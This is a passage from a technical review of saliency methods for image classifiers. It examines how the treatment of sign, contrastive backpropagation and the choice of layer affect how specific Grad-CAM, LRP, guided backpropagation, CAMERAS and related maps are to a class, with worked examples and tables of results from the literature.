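The vector $m_c$ selects the class, and $N^+$ is the matrix of shares computed like $Z^+$ but with the sign of every weight flipped. In the cat-and-dog example, $Z^+$ assigns all the relevance to fur and $N^+$ assigns it all to muzzles, so the method starts its backward pass with +1 on fur and −1 on muzzles. Contrastive LRP, a related method, subtracts a map for all the other logits from the map for the chosen logit.

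Sixt and colleagues object that neither method stops the convergence in the layers below. The two-unit example suggests how subtraction can still help. After five layers, the signals for the two classes are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505). Their difference is about (0.01, −0.01), which after rescaling is the original contrast between the classes. The information about the class is still there, but it is small compared with the common pattern, which subtraction removes. This works only while the difference is larger than the rounding error, and with more than two units the differences gradually become more alike. This account fits the mixed results of contrastive excitation backpropagation, which selects the right region well but doesn't restore class-specific detail within it. According to Sixt and colleagues, additional fully connected layers would make its maps insensitive to the class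 again.

Taking the gradient after the softmax brings in the other classes without any special rule. The derivative of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial a} = P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a} - \sum_j P_j\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial a}\Big) = P_c\sum_j P_j\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a}-\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial a}\Big)$$

The softmax probability depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same function to every logit leaves its gradient unchanged. In the example with derivatives −1 and −3, and a probability of one half for each class, the derivative of the target's probability is 0.5 with or without the added function. Each rival class counts in proportion to its probability, so when the target is "cat" in a photo of a cat and a dog, the main comparison is with "dog". Cai derives the corresponding result for Grad-CAM. Before the final ReLU, the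 map from the softmax output combines the logit maps of all classes, subtracting the other classes' maps from the target's.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-implements an earlier proposal to start backpropagation from the softmax for this reason. It confirms that the maps become contrastive and extends the approach to more methods and to vision transformers. For some methods, the reviewers had to remove ReLUs or introduce the contrast in another way. That makes sense, since a rule that discards negative signals during backpropagation would also discard much of the comparison between classes.

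One drawback of the softmax is that its gradient can be very small. If the network is 99.9% certain of "cat", the probabilities of all other classes add up to 0.001, so the gradient for "cat" is tiny. Rescaling the map fixes this unless the numbers are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient is also tiny for a class with a very low probability, because it is multiplied by $P_c$. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes this factor.

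Gradients taken before and after the softmax also differ in meaning. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes an activation that raises all logits equally. The derivative of a softmax score with respect to this activation is zero, while the derivative of a logit can have any value. If every animal class relies equally on a channel for eyes, and the network gives nearly all the probability to animal classes, the softmax map will leave the eyes dark. This is correct if the map is meant to explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog", but the eyes may still have helped it recognise an animal.

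### A defence of the suppressed maps

Zheng and colleagues accept that maps from positive propagation change little when the upper layers become random, but they dispute that this makes the maps useless, since they read them as the information that the network uses. They place guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z-plus rule in one family, which they call negative filtering rules. Write $W_l$ for the weights of layer l, $M_l$ for the matrix that marks its active ReLUs and $A_{l-1}$ for the activations that enter it. A filtering rule changes ordinary backpropagation by setting some terms to zero:

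$$r_{l-1} = F_l(W_l M_l)\,r_l$$

It is a negative filtering rule if, whenever it removes anything, the signal becomes more similar to the activations:

$$\langle A_{l-1},\,F_l(W_lM_l)\,r_l\rangle > \langle A_{l-1},\,W_lM_l\,r_l\rangle$$

In guided backpropagation, if we ignore biases, the right-hand side equals the sum of activation times signal over the units of layer l. Activations are never negative, so deleting negative signals can only increase the sum.

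RectGrad fits the definition less well than Zheng and colleagues claim. If three units have products of −1, 3 and 15 and the threshold is 10, RectGrad keeps only the 15, while the full sum is 17. The inequality holds only when the negative products that RectGrad removes outweigh the positive ones it removes.

Their first theorem generalises the result of Nie and colleagues beyond Gaussian weights and guided backpropagation. Any negative filtering rule returns approximately the input image when applied to a random network with one hidden layer, provided the layer has enough units and its weight vectors have mean zero and no preferred direction.

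A second theorem extends the idea to deeper networks, assuming that a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. A signal that matches the layer's activations then produces a map at least as similar to the input as a signal with independent random values does. A match in an upper layer therefore improves the match in the layer below. Randomising the upper weights doesn't prevent the match, so the map still resembles the input.

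On VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient rule with a filtering rule one layer at a time, starting at the top. The cosine similarity between map and image rose as they replaced more layers. It rose further with random weights than with trained weights, whose vectors are less orthogonal and vary more in length. Sending a layer's activations down in place of the signal gave the closest match.

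Zheng and colleagues' tests against the earlier theories are less decisive than they suggest. To challenge the image-recovery theory, they compared Gaussian weights with weights spread evenly around a ring, which also have no preferred direction, and with weights whose entries are uniform between −1 and 1, which do have one. They say the older theory predicts the best recovery for Gaussian weights. The ring weights did about as well as the Gaussian weights and the uniform weights did much worse, which supports their broader condition. But Nie and colleagues assumed Gaussian weights only to prove their theorem, and the theorem doesn't imply that other weights would do worse.

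Zheng and colleagues challenged the convergence theory by removing weights instead of randomising them. For example, they kept only 0.25% of the inputs of a fully connected layer, or only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps then lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues consider this a refutation because they take the theory to mean that no change to the top layers can affect the map. However, the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes matrices with zero columns or orthogonal columns, and removing nearly all weights produces matrices close to these. Under the same theory, convolutions also converge slowly across positions, so the upper layers could still change which regions are bright.

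Binder and colleagues hold that a few large activations dominate the map and survive randomisation. In a third test, Zheng and colleagues checked this by starting the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations or only the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed in the lower layers but were the same in the upper layers, so large activations can't be the whole explanation.

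Under this defence, the maps still have a use. Zheng and colleagues fed a CIFAR-10 network's guided backpropagation maps back into it as if they were photos. The network was more often right about the original photos when its decision hardly changed than when it changed a lot. The maps evidently contain information that matters to the network, which also fits their good results in tests where researchers cover parts of the image. They can help researchers find the layer at which the background or colour is lost.

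But the defence doesn't show that the maps explain one class rather than another, and on this point the new theory supports the critics. If the map persists after randomisation because it matches the activations, it does so for every class, since the activations are the same whichever logit the user picks.

An example from Zheng and colleagues shows the difference. A network mistook a loupe, a small magnifying glass, for a tub. In their maps, a drain and a human figure become more prominent from layer to layer while colour and background fade, and they conclude that features of a tub misled the network. The maps indicate that information about the drain reached the upper layers, but not whether it raised the score for "tub" more than the score for "loupe". Testing that would require comparing the two classes on the same photo, and their main experiments never change the class being explained.

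## Experiments that change only the treatment of sign

Even at a single layer, the treatment of sign can move the brightest point of a map from one animal to another. Suppose a layer has just two positions, L on a dog and R on a cat, and the user asks about "dog". Three channels contribute to the map (the numbers are again invented):

| Channel | Activations at L, R | Gradients at L, R | Signed average | Average after zeroing negatives | Average of absolute values |
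|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.2, −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Map at L, R** | | | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 1.1 |

With the signs kept, channel 2 more than cancels channel 3 on the cat, so the sum at R is −0.3, which the final ReLU turns into 0. Zeroing the negative gradient first leaves channel 2 with a small positive weight, so the cat appears with a value of 0.4, though the dog is still brighter. Taking absolute values turns the strongest evidence against "dog" into the largest weight, and the map is brightest on the cat.

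In ResNet-50's last layer, channel 2 would have the same gradient at both positions. If that gradient were −0.6, zeroing negative gradients would give the map (0.9, 0.3), and taking absolute values would give a tie, (0.9, 0.9).

### Grad-CAM with and without the sign

Khakzar and colleagues made this kind of comparison on VGG-16. They took methods that drop the sign and built versions that keep it, and vice versa. For each version, they measured the max-min class correlation over all images of VOC 2007. They also ran the original and restricted pointing games on the images with several object classes.

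For positive aggregation, their main pair is Grad-CAM and a variant that takes absolute values before summing over channels. Grad-CAM++ zeroes negative gradients instead. FullGrad, a method that adds up maps from every layer, takes absolute values within each layer. The gap is the original pointing score minus the restricted one:

| Method | Max-min correlation | Original game (%) | Restricted game (%) | Gap |
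|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 | 25.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 | 12.1 |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4 | 50.5 | 7.9 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values | 0.69 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 2.3 |
| The same, summed over all layers | 0.92 | 58.1 | 56.2 | 1.9 |

Under the earlier formula for images with exactly two classes, the second object's own map would hit that object more often than the top class's map would. The difference would be about 50 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 24 with Grad-CAM++ and 5 with the absolute-value variant.

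Restricted scores can exceed 50% because one peak can count for both objects where their annotations overlap, for example if the box around a sofa contains the box around a cat. With two classes per image, a score of 58.1% means the peak counted for both objects in at least 16% of the images. The absolute-value variant's 60.4% in the original game therefore probably includes many peaks that would have counted for either class.

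At earlier layers, the absolute-value variant became almost completely class-blind. Its correlation was 0.94 in the fourth block of VGG-16 and 0.98 to 0.99 in the first three, where the maps looked like outlines of whatever stood out in the image. Grad-CAM++ had lower correlations, from 0.23 in the fourth block to 0.65 in the first, which Khakzar and colleagues attribute to arbitrary bright areas in its maps. The 0.23 isn't evidence of class discrimination, because Grad-CAM++ scored 36.3% in the original game at that layer and 37.1% in the restricted one.

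### Why absolute values do more damage than zeroing

The activations don't depend on which class the user asks about, so only the channel weights can make a Grad-CAM map class-specific. Write each weight as the average over all channels plus a deviation, $w^c_k = \bar w^c + d^c_k$. Before the final ReLU, the map is

$$\sum_k w^c_k A^k = \bar w^c \sum_k A^k + \sum_k d^c_k A^k$$

The term with $\bar w^c$ is the total activation, which gives a picture that differs between classes only in brightness. If positive and negative weights roughly balance, the average weight is near zero and this picture almost disappears. Removing the sign makes the average weight positive, so the picture reappears.

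To estimate how strong the effect could be, suppose the weights for two classes are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. With many channels, the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is close to 0. It rises to 1/π, or 0.32, after zeroing the negative weights, and to 2/π, or 0.64, after taking absolute values. The corresponding correlations that Khakzar and colleagues measured at the last layer were 0.03, 0.37 and 0.69. This rough model gets the order right, but the close match is partly a coincidence, because their figures compare edges in the finished maps and real weights for two classes aren't independent.

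In another variant, Khakzar and colleagues left out the activations and applied positive aggregation to the gradients alone. The correlation was then 0.29 at the last layer and at most 0.43 at any other, and every block had a gap of 5 to 9 points. This fits the explanation, since the shared picture comes from the activations.

### Three pairs of propagation rules

To test positive propagation, Khakzar and colleagues compared three rules with versions that let negative signals through. Guided backpropagation without its sign condition is simply the plain gradient. RectGrad's counterpart passes a signal whenever the *size* of activation times signal exceeds the threshold, so strongly negative signals get through as well. The two LRP rules come from a single formula:

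$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik}+\gamma w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k$$

This is a signed rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows without limit. In the earlier example with contributions of 2, 2 and −3, γ = 1 gives shares of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6, which lie between the shares from the signed rule and those from the z-plus rule.

| Rule | Max-min correlation | Original game (%) | Restricted game (%) |
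|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad, negative signals allowed | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| LRP, z-plus | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| LRP, signed | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |

All three positive rules draw nearly the same map for every class. Allowing negative signals hardly improved LRP's ability to locate objects, but it made the map depend on the class. The same change improved RectGrad in both respects, which is surprising because Kim and colleagues had judged the maps of a very similar variant worse by eye.

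Khakzar and colleagues ran the cascading randomisation test on 1,000 ImageNet images and found the same division among the rules. RectGrad and z-plus were as insensitive to randomisation as guided backpropagation, while the maps from the counterparts of all three rules changed. Among the aggregation methods, the absolute-value variant of Grad-CAM also continued to produce much the same maps, and Grad-CAM++ became less sensitive when they applied it to earlier layers.

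### How far the conclusion holds

Khakzar and colleagues conclude that positive aggregation and positive propagation both tend to make saliency methods less sensitive to the class. The evidence for propagation on VGG-16 is strong, because three different pairs show the same effect and the convergence of non-negative matrix products predicts the z-plus result.

In aggregation, "positive" refers to two operations with quite different effects. At the last layer, taking absolute values removed about nine tenths of the gap between the two pointing games, whereas Grad-CAM++ removed about half. The absolute-value variant can fairly be called class-insensitive, but Grad-CAM++ is only less class-sensitive than Grad-CAM.

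Grad-CAM++ isn't a pure test of zeroing either, because it also multiplies the gradients by its own coefficients. Lerma and Lucas found that these coefficients hardly matter on VGG-16, so the comparison is probably close to one. Running their Grad-CAM⁺, which leaves the coefficients out, would have removed this uncertainty.

The results from earlier layers don't isolate the effect of sign, because Khakzar and colleagues give no scores for signed Grad-CAM at these layers, where it performs badly. The correlations near 1 could therefore come from the choice of layer as well as from the absolute values.

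Keeping the sign during propagation also doesn't guarantee a class-specific map. Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge that plain gradient maps still look class-insensitive on many images, and leave this for later study. The maps may look this way because they usually show absolute values, which removes the sign at the last step.

### Why Grad-CAM++ can still score well

These results don't contradict the favourable ones for Grad-CAM++, because the experiments measure different things. Chattopadhyay and colleagues and Lerma and Lucas relied on confidence tests, which hardly penalise a map for the dog if it also keeps the cat visible. The same applies to the ablation of Grad-CAM++.

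The clearest illustration comes from Zeng, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Abs-CAM*. The initial stage of their method is Grad-CAM with absolute gradients, so it is nearly the same as the variant that did so badly in the restricted pointing game. On VGG-16 and ImageNet pictures, it was slightly better than Grad-CAM on every test:

| Test | Grad-CAM | Absolute gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 41.5% | 39.8% |
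| Increase in confidence (higher is better) | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.4626 | 0.4712 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.1110 | 0.1107 |
| Pointing accuracy (higher is better) | 58.9% | 60.1% |

The pointing test used 300 images, so the difference is about four images. On VOC images with several classes, taking absolute values lowered Grad-CAM's score by almost 14 points. The results probably differ because most ImageNet pictures show one main object, so a map of whatever stands out usually points to the right thing.

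Zeng and colleagues switched the target class on one photo, which VGG-16 classified as "bull mastiff" with 47.84% confidence and "tiger cat" with 0.31%. The map moved to the correct animal each time. However, they used the full method, whose second stage masks the image with the initial map, runs it through the network again and uses the class probability as a weight. This stage may have restored some of the class information.

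*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, credits Abs-CAM with reducing noise from negative gradients and improving results on the deletion, insertion and pointing tests. On single-object images, a map that doesn't distinguish between classes can pass these tests.

Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, argue for using the absolute values of pixel gradients. They average these values over several copies of the image with random noise added, so a pixel with gradients of +3 and −3 in two copies gets 3 rather than 0. They then fade out pixels whose gradients vary little between copies. The earlier example of the black cat suggests that ignoring the sign is easier to defend at the pixels than inside the network.

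Huang and Liu report that their method outperformed other gradient-based methods on ResNet-50, EfficientNet and DenseNet161. Their own measure, RCAP, multiplies the share of saliency in the brightest areas by the network's confidence when its input contains only those areas, but it does not compare the maps for two classes.

### Evidence from other networks

Rebuffi and colleagues provide the closest comparison on another architecture. Three of the methods they tested combine gradients with activations but treat the sign differently. The linear approximation adds up the signed products over channels, whereas selective NormGrad uses the length of the vector of positive products. Plain NormGrad multiplies the length of the gradient vector by that of the activation vector, so the sign plays no part. The table shows pointing accuracy on the difficult VOC images, using the best layer for each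 method:

| Method | VGG-16 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation, signs kept | 74.5 | 81.9 |
| Selective NormGrad, negatives zeroed | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| NormGrad, signs ignored | 64.8 | 72.2 |

The order is the same on both networks and agrees with the results of Khakzar and colleagues. The comparison doesn't test sign alone, because a vector's length differs from a sum in other ways too. In the example with the corgi and the spider, the two maps had a strong negative correlation when the signs were kept and a strong positive one with selective NormGrad.

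Without the activations, the order reverses. On the same images, signed sums of gradients scored 57.9% on VGG-16 and 62.9% on ResNet-50, while the largest absolute gradient scored 66.4% and 70.3%. This may be because many of the gradients at a given position belong to channels that are inactive there, so their sum doesn't measure the net evidence at that position.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) repeats the max-min test on two datasets and two pretrained networks. Guided backpropagation again had the worst class sensitivity, with almost identical maps for "cat" and "bed". Grad-CAM's correlations were near zero or negative.

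Other measures of class sensitivity can mislead. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measures it by the average distance between the maps for two classes. For deep Taylor decomposition, this distance was zero on some images and large on others. The large distances arose because the map was blank for a class with a negative logit, so they don't show that the method located two different objects.

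Zeroing often improves how well a map covers one labelled object. Oh and Noh found that it helped in three of four cases, and in all four with a score that searches for the best brightness threshold. *DEX-AR* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language models, which generate text about images. Zeroing negative attention gradients raised overlap from 24.54 to 33.05 points on LLaVA, but by only 2 points on Florence-2 and 0.65 on PaliGemma.

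*CAM Back Again* (2024) suggests an explanation. In ConvNeXt and SLaK, two newer convolutional networks, many channels with negative weights for the correct class are active in the same places as the channels with positive weights. A signed sum would then darken the object itself. In a third network, RepLKNet, fewer of these channels are active. Zeroing the negative weights should therefore help when their channels are active on the target and hurt when they are active on an object of another class.

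### Later methods that keep the sign

*A matter of attitude* (Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda, 2023) splits the pixel gradients into two maps. The positive map shows pixels that would raise the score if they were brighter, and the negative map shows pixels that would raise it if they were darker. In a deletion test, the researchers painted pixels black and tracked how often the network kept its original prediction, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The area fell from 0.26 with the usual unsigned map to 0.14 with the positive map on a ResNet-18 they trained from scratch on ten ImageNet classes, and from 0.49 to 0.37 on a pretrained ConvNeXt. Painting pixels white in the order of the negative map gave similar gains.

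The test favours positive maps by design, because they contain exactly the pixels whose darkening should lower the score, while unsigned maps also include pixels whose darkening should raise it. The experiment still shows that the sign of a pixel's gradient predicts the effect of large changes, not just tiny ones.

Llorente and colleagues also made an "active" map, which keeps a pixel only if its gradient is larger for the predicted class than for any other. The active map never beat the positive map in the blackening test, although one would expect the comparison between classes to help. It is at a disadvantage in this test because it runs out of pixels after about half the image.

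Signed Grad-CAM can also fail to separate classes. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the brightest 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's two highest-scored classes. They tested five CAM methods on four convolutional networks and two datasets, and a method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. Most methods failed, and they illustrate the problem with ordinary Grad-CAM. Some overlap is legitimate when, for instance, the top two classes are breeds that fit the same dog, but the researchers also report failures for unrelated classes.

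Their remedy, also called CASE, averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. With $\gamma_u$ for the target's gradient and $\bar\gamma$ for the average, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the result is

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

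Suppose the target class has gradients of 2 and 3 for two channels, and its rivals average 2 and 1. The method subtracts 1.4 times that average, which leaves −0.8 and 1.6. The first channel, which matters equally to the target and its rivals, now counts slightly against the target, while the second, which matters more to the target, still counts in its favor.

This works only if negative weights are allowed. If the rivals' average is positive in every channel, anything left after the subtraction must be negative in some channel to be perpendicular to that average. CASE therefore applies its ReLU only after summing over channels, which is where Cai argues it belongs. In the tests of Williamson and colleagues, CASE had less overlap between classes than the other methods. When they altered the 5% of pixels that were brightest in a map, the network's confidence generally fell about as much for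 CASE as for the other methods.

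## The case for using only the last convolutional layer

In the earlier experiments, most of the maps that clearly separated one class from another came from the last convolutional layer. People who recommend using only that layer argue that class information emerges late in the network. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which cats, dogs and sofas all have, and only later layers combine these into something like a cat's face. A map from an early layer has more cells, but they argue that the extra cells add detail about the image without explaining the class score.

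### Why Grad-CAM fails at early layers

Grad-CAM's formula keeps class and position apart. Write $\alpha^c$ for the list of channel weights for class c, and $A_{ij}$ for the list of activations at row i and column j. Before the final ReLU, the map is

$$L^c_{ij} = \alpha^c \cdot A_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid, so the weights for a class are the same at every position. Differences between positions in a class's map therefore come only from the activations, which don't depend on the class. In an early layer, a patch of fur on a cat and a similar patch on a dog produce nearly the same activations. The "cat" map multiplies both by the same weights, so the two patches get nearly the same value. The same happens in the "dog" map, which uses a different set of weights.

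Subtracting one map from the other shows what it would take to separate the animals:

$$L^{\text{cat}}_{ij} - L^{\text{dog}}_{ij} = (\alpha^{\text{cat}} - \alpha^{\text{dog}})\cdot A_{ij}$$

Each value in the map is a linear function of the activations at a single position. The maps for cat and dog can differ in the right places only if such a function can distinguish cat from dog. At the end of VGG-16's first block, its inputs would be 64 activations that all depend on the same 5 by 5 pixels.

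The averaging also discards class information that the gradients contain. Suppose a channel for slanted edges has activation 1 on both the cat's ear and the dog's ear, and the "cat" score has derivative +4 at the cat's ear and −2 at the dog's. The average of these two gradients is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both ears a value of 1. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give 4 for the cat's ear and −2 for the dog's. Rebuffi and colleagues say this is why methods that don't average, such as NormGrad, work better at early layers.

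To measure where class information appears, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer. Accuracy rose with depth in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They also measured how much the average activations vary between images. This spread generally rose with depth too, but fell in the last two layers of VGG-16 while accuracy continued to rise. They consider accuracy more reliable because the spread also depends on the overall scale of the activations.

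At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's pointing accuracy was 90.3% on all VOC 2007 images and 82.3% on the difficult ones. At most other layers, it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image.

However, the last layer wasn't best for every method. The plain gradient did best on ResNet-50's 28-by-28 grid, where it scored 70.3% on the difficult images. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) reported 56.8% for the gradient at the pixels on the same images. Choosing a better layer therefore raised the gradient's score by more than 13 points, but it was still 12 points below Grad-CAM's score at the last layer.

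### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradient maps at the pixels, so a comparison between them mixes the effect of the method with that of the layer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) separated the two in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They cut the network at a chosen layer, treated everything before the cut as fixed preprocessing, and applied each method to the rest. They did this at the pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The journal version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), extends this to seven networks and to cuts at every depth.

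They scored the maps with the grid pointing game, using 500 two-by-two grids, which gave 2,000 maps per method. The network had classified each picture with at least 99% confidence when the picture was shown alone.

At the pixels, gradient times input and integrated gradients were hardly better than chance. Grad-CAM and most related methods had median scores below the 25% that a uniform map would get, and their maps traced edges in all four pictures. Gradient times input and integrated gradients improved steadily with depth, and at the last layer they located the class about as well as Grad-CAM, which stayed poor until close to that layer. The pattern was the same in all seven networks.

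Most of Grad-CAM's usual advantage over these two methods therefore comes from the choice of layer. Rao and colleagues plot the localisation scores without listing them, so the exact share is unknown, but they describe the differences between some methods as essentially vanishing. Part of this agreement in the ResNets follows from the definitions, because gradient times activation summed over channels equals the Grad-CAM map up to a constant factor when every position has the same gradient. The VGG networks are therefore more informative.

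The choice of layer is only part of the explanation, though. On the VGG networks, several methods related to Grad-CAM, including Grad-CAM++, improved less and still located the class poorly on about half of the grids at the last layer.

Rao and colleagues also found that blurring a pixel-level map can make it behave like a late one. They smoothed the maps with a Gaussian kernel and checked whether a method did well on the same grids as last-layer Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores:

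| Map at the pixels | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, blurred with a 129-pixel kernel | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input, blurred with a 129-pixel kernel | 0.41 | 0.16 |

With a 257-pixel kernel on VGG-19, integrated gradients at the pixels even scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer.

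This is probably because the values at neighbouring pixels cancel. In a ReLU network, gradient times input, summed over all pixels, equals the logit apart from bias terms. If each part of the score depends on a fairly small region, the sum over that region is a good estimate of the region's contribution, even though its individual pixels look like noise. The 129-pixel kernel has a standard deviation of 32 pixels, which happens to be the cell spacing in a ResNet's last grid.

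Class information is present in the pixel-level map, so it isn't confined to late layers, which weakens part of the late-layer argument. This result supports the rest of the argument, because the class information becomes visible only after blurring removes the fine detail that was the reason for using pixels.

Blurring gradient times input hardly helped on the ResNets or on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which recentres the network's internal values around zero. Rao and colleagues suspect that this recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions.

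*Playing the network backward* (2026) brings the maps to a common grid more directly, by averaging each one over cells of 16 by 16 pixels before a pointing game. The leading methods' scores moved closer together, and Grad-CAM was still among the best on ResNet-50.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) seems to contradict the late-layer view, because it scored well at every depth in the grid tests. Rao and colleagues mainly used a version with a signed rule in the fully connected layers and the z-plus rule in nearly all convolutional layers. They attribute its success to how it handles signs. With only positive weights below the last convolutional layer, a region that receives negative relevance at that layer tends to stay negative down to the input, so the pixel-level map keeps the last layer's localisation. When they gave positive contributions little or no extra weight in the convolutional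 layers, the pixel-level maps localised poorly.

As the randomisation results of Sixt and colleagues also suggest, LRP's high scores don't show that its pixel-level detail is about the class.

They also don't show that the map is faithful to the network. Rao and colleagues altered VGG-19 so that only one picture in the grid could affect a given logit. They then added two units that carried the total activation of the other three pictures, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancelled, so the output stayed the same. Because the z-plus rule ignores the negative unit, it assigned nearly all the relevance to pictures that had no influence on the score.

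### Guided Grad-CAM

If the last layer holds the class information but has a coarse grid, one can try to add the detail afterwards. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. With $L^c(p)$ for the enlarged Grad-CAM map at pixel p and $B(p)$ for guided backpropagation, the result is

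$$G^c(p) = L^c(p)\,B(p)$$

In one test, 43 crowd workers looked at maps made from photos that contained objects of exactly two classes. Each map was for one of the classes, and the workers had to identify which. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, so guided backpropagation did not help them identify the class, while Guided Grad-CAM helped modestly.

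All of that advantage probably comes from the Grad-CAM factor. The formula leaves the class out of $B(p)$ because guided backpropagation draws nearly the same map for every class. The Grad-CAM factor does depend on the class, but it comes from interpolation between coarse cells, so it changes little from one pixel to the next. For two neighbouring pixels p and q where the map isn't zero,

$$\frac{G^c(p)}{G^c(q)} \approx \frac{B(p)}{B(q)}$$

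and the right-hand side is the same for every class. Suppose guided backpropagation gives the values 0, 9, 1 and 8 to four pixels across a cat's whiskers. If the Grad-CAM value there is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the products are (0, 7.2, 0.8, 6.4) and (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8). The whiskers look like a reason for the "cat" score, but the "dog" map contains the same whiskers, only eight times fainter.

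The workers could answer correctly by noticing which animal was brighter, so the study doesn't test whether the detail means anything. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM, like guided backpropagation, fails the parameter randomisation test.

### CAMERAS

CAMERAS gets a finer grid from the last layer by enlarging the input image, since a convolutional network produces a larger final grid from a larger input. When the image is enlarged to 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, ResNet-50's last grid has about 32 by 32 cells instead of 7 by 7. Each cell then corresponds to about 7 by 7 pixels of the original image rather than 32 by 32.

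The algorithm of Jalwana and colleagues works as follows:

1. Enlarge the image in steps, from 224 pixels a side to about 1,000. They use seven steps.
2. At each size, run the network and check that it still predicts the same class. If it doesn't, skip this size.
3. Take the activations and the gradients at the last convolutional layer and resize both to 224 by 224.
4. Average the activations over all sizes, and do the same with the gradients.
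5. Multiply the two averages position by position, sum over channels, set negative sums to zero and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

With bars for the averages over sizes and $W^k$ for the gradients of channel k, the map before rescaling is

$$\Psi = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar W^k \odot \bar A^k\Big)$$

Unlike Grad-CAM, the method of Jalwana and colleagues doesn't average the gradients over positions. They argue that a single weight per channel loses information, but that the separate gradients at one image size are too noisy to use directly. They average over several sizes to try to reduce that noise.

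The pointing game shows a large gain on one network and a small one on the other. Each entry gives the accuracy on all images and then on the difficult ones, in percent:

| Dataset and network | Grad-CAM | CAMERAS |
|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, VGG-16 | 86.6 / 74.0 | 86.2 / 76.2 |
| VOC 2007, ResNet-50 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 94.2 / 88.8 |
| COCO, VGG-16 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 55.4 / 50.7 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 57.3 / 52.3 | 69.9 / 66.4 |

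Jalwana and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet-50 being the better classifier. Alternatively, VGG-16 may have less to gain because it already has a 14-by-14 grid. The larger inputs seem to produce most of the gain. The position-specific gradients are probably not the cause, because the gradient at the end of ResNet-50 is the same at every position, so keeping the positions separate changes nothing.

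Jalwana and colleagues measured sharpness by dividing the network's confidence in the masked image by the map's average brightness, so a map scores well if it highlights little and the network stays confident. On ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM 2.33. In another test, the CAMERAS map changed as soon as they randomised ResNet's last layer. These are good signs, but neither test compares the fine detail for two classes in one photo, which is where Guided Grad-CAM fails.

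The method takes a lot of computation. The largest copy of the image has about 20 times as many pixels as the original. If the seven sizes are evenly spaced, the network processes roughly 60 times as many pixels as it does for Grad-CAM.

The map may also not explain the network's original decision, which it made on the 224-pixel image. A cat's eye that is 10 pixels wide in that image is about 45 pixels wide in the largest copy, where it may activate different channels. Step 2 guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same, so the network may reach it in a different way.

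### Fusion-CAM

Other methods change a late map without making its grid finer. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, combine Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which uses each channel's activations as a mask on the image and weights the channel by the class score that the network gives to the masked image. They first set the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM values to zero. They then add the two maps, weighting each by the confidence that the network retains when it sees only the highlighted area. Finally, they merge this sum, $L_1$, with the Score-CAM map, $L_2$ (both again weighted by retained confidence), at every pixel:

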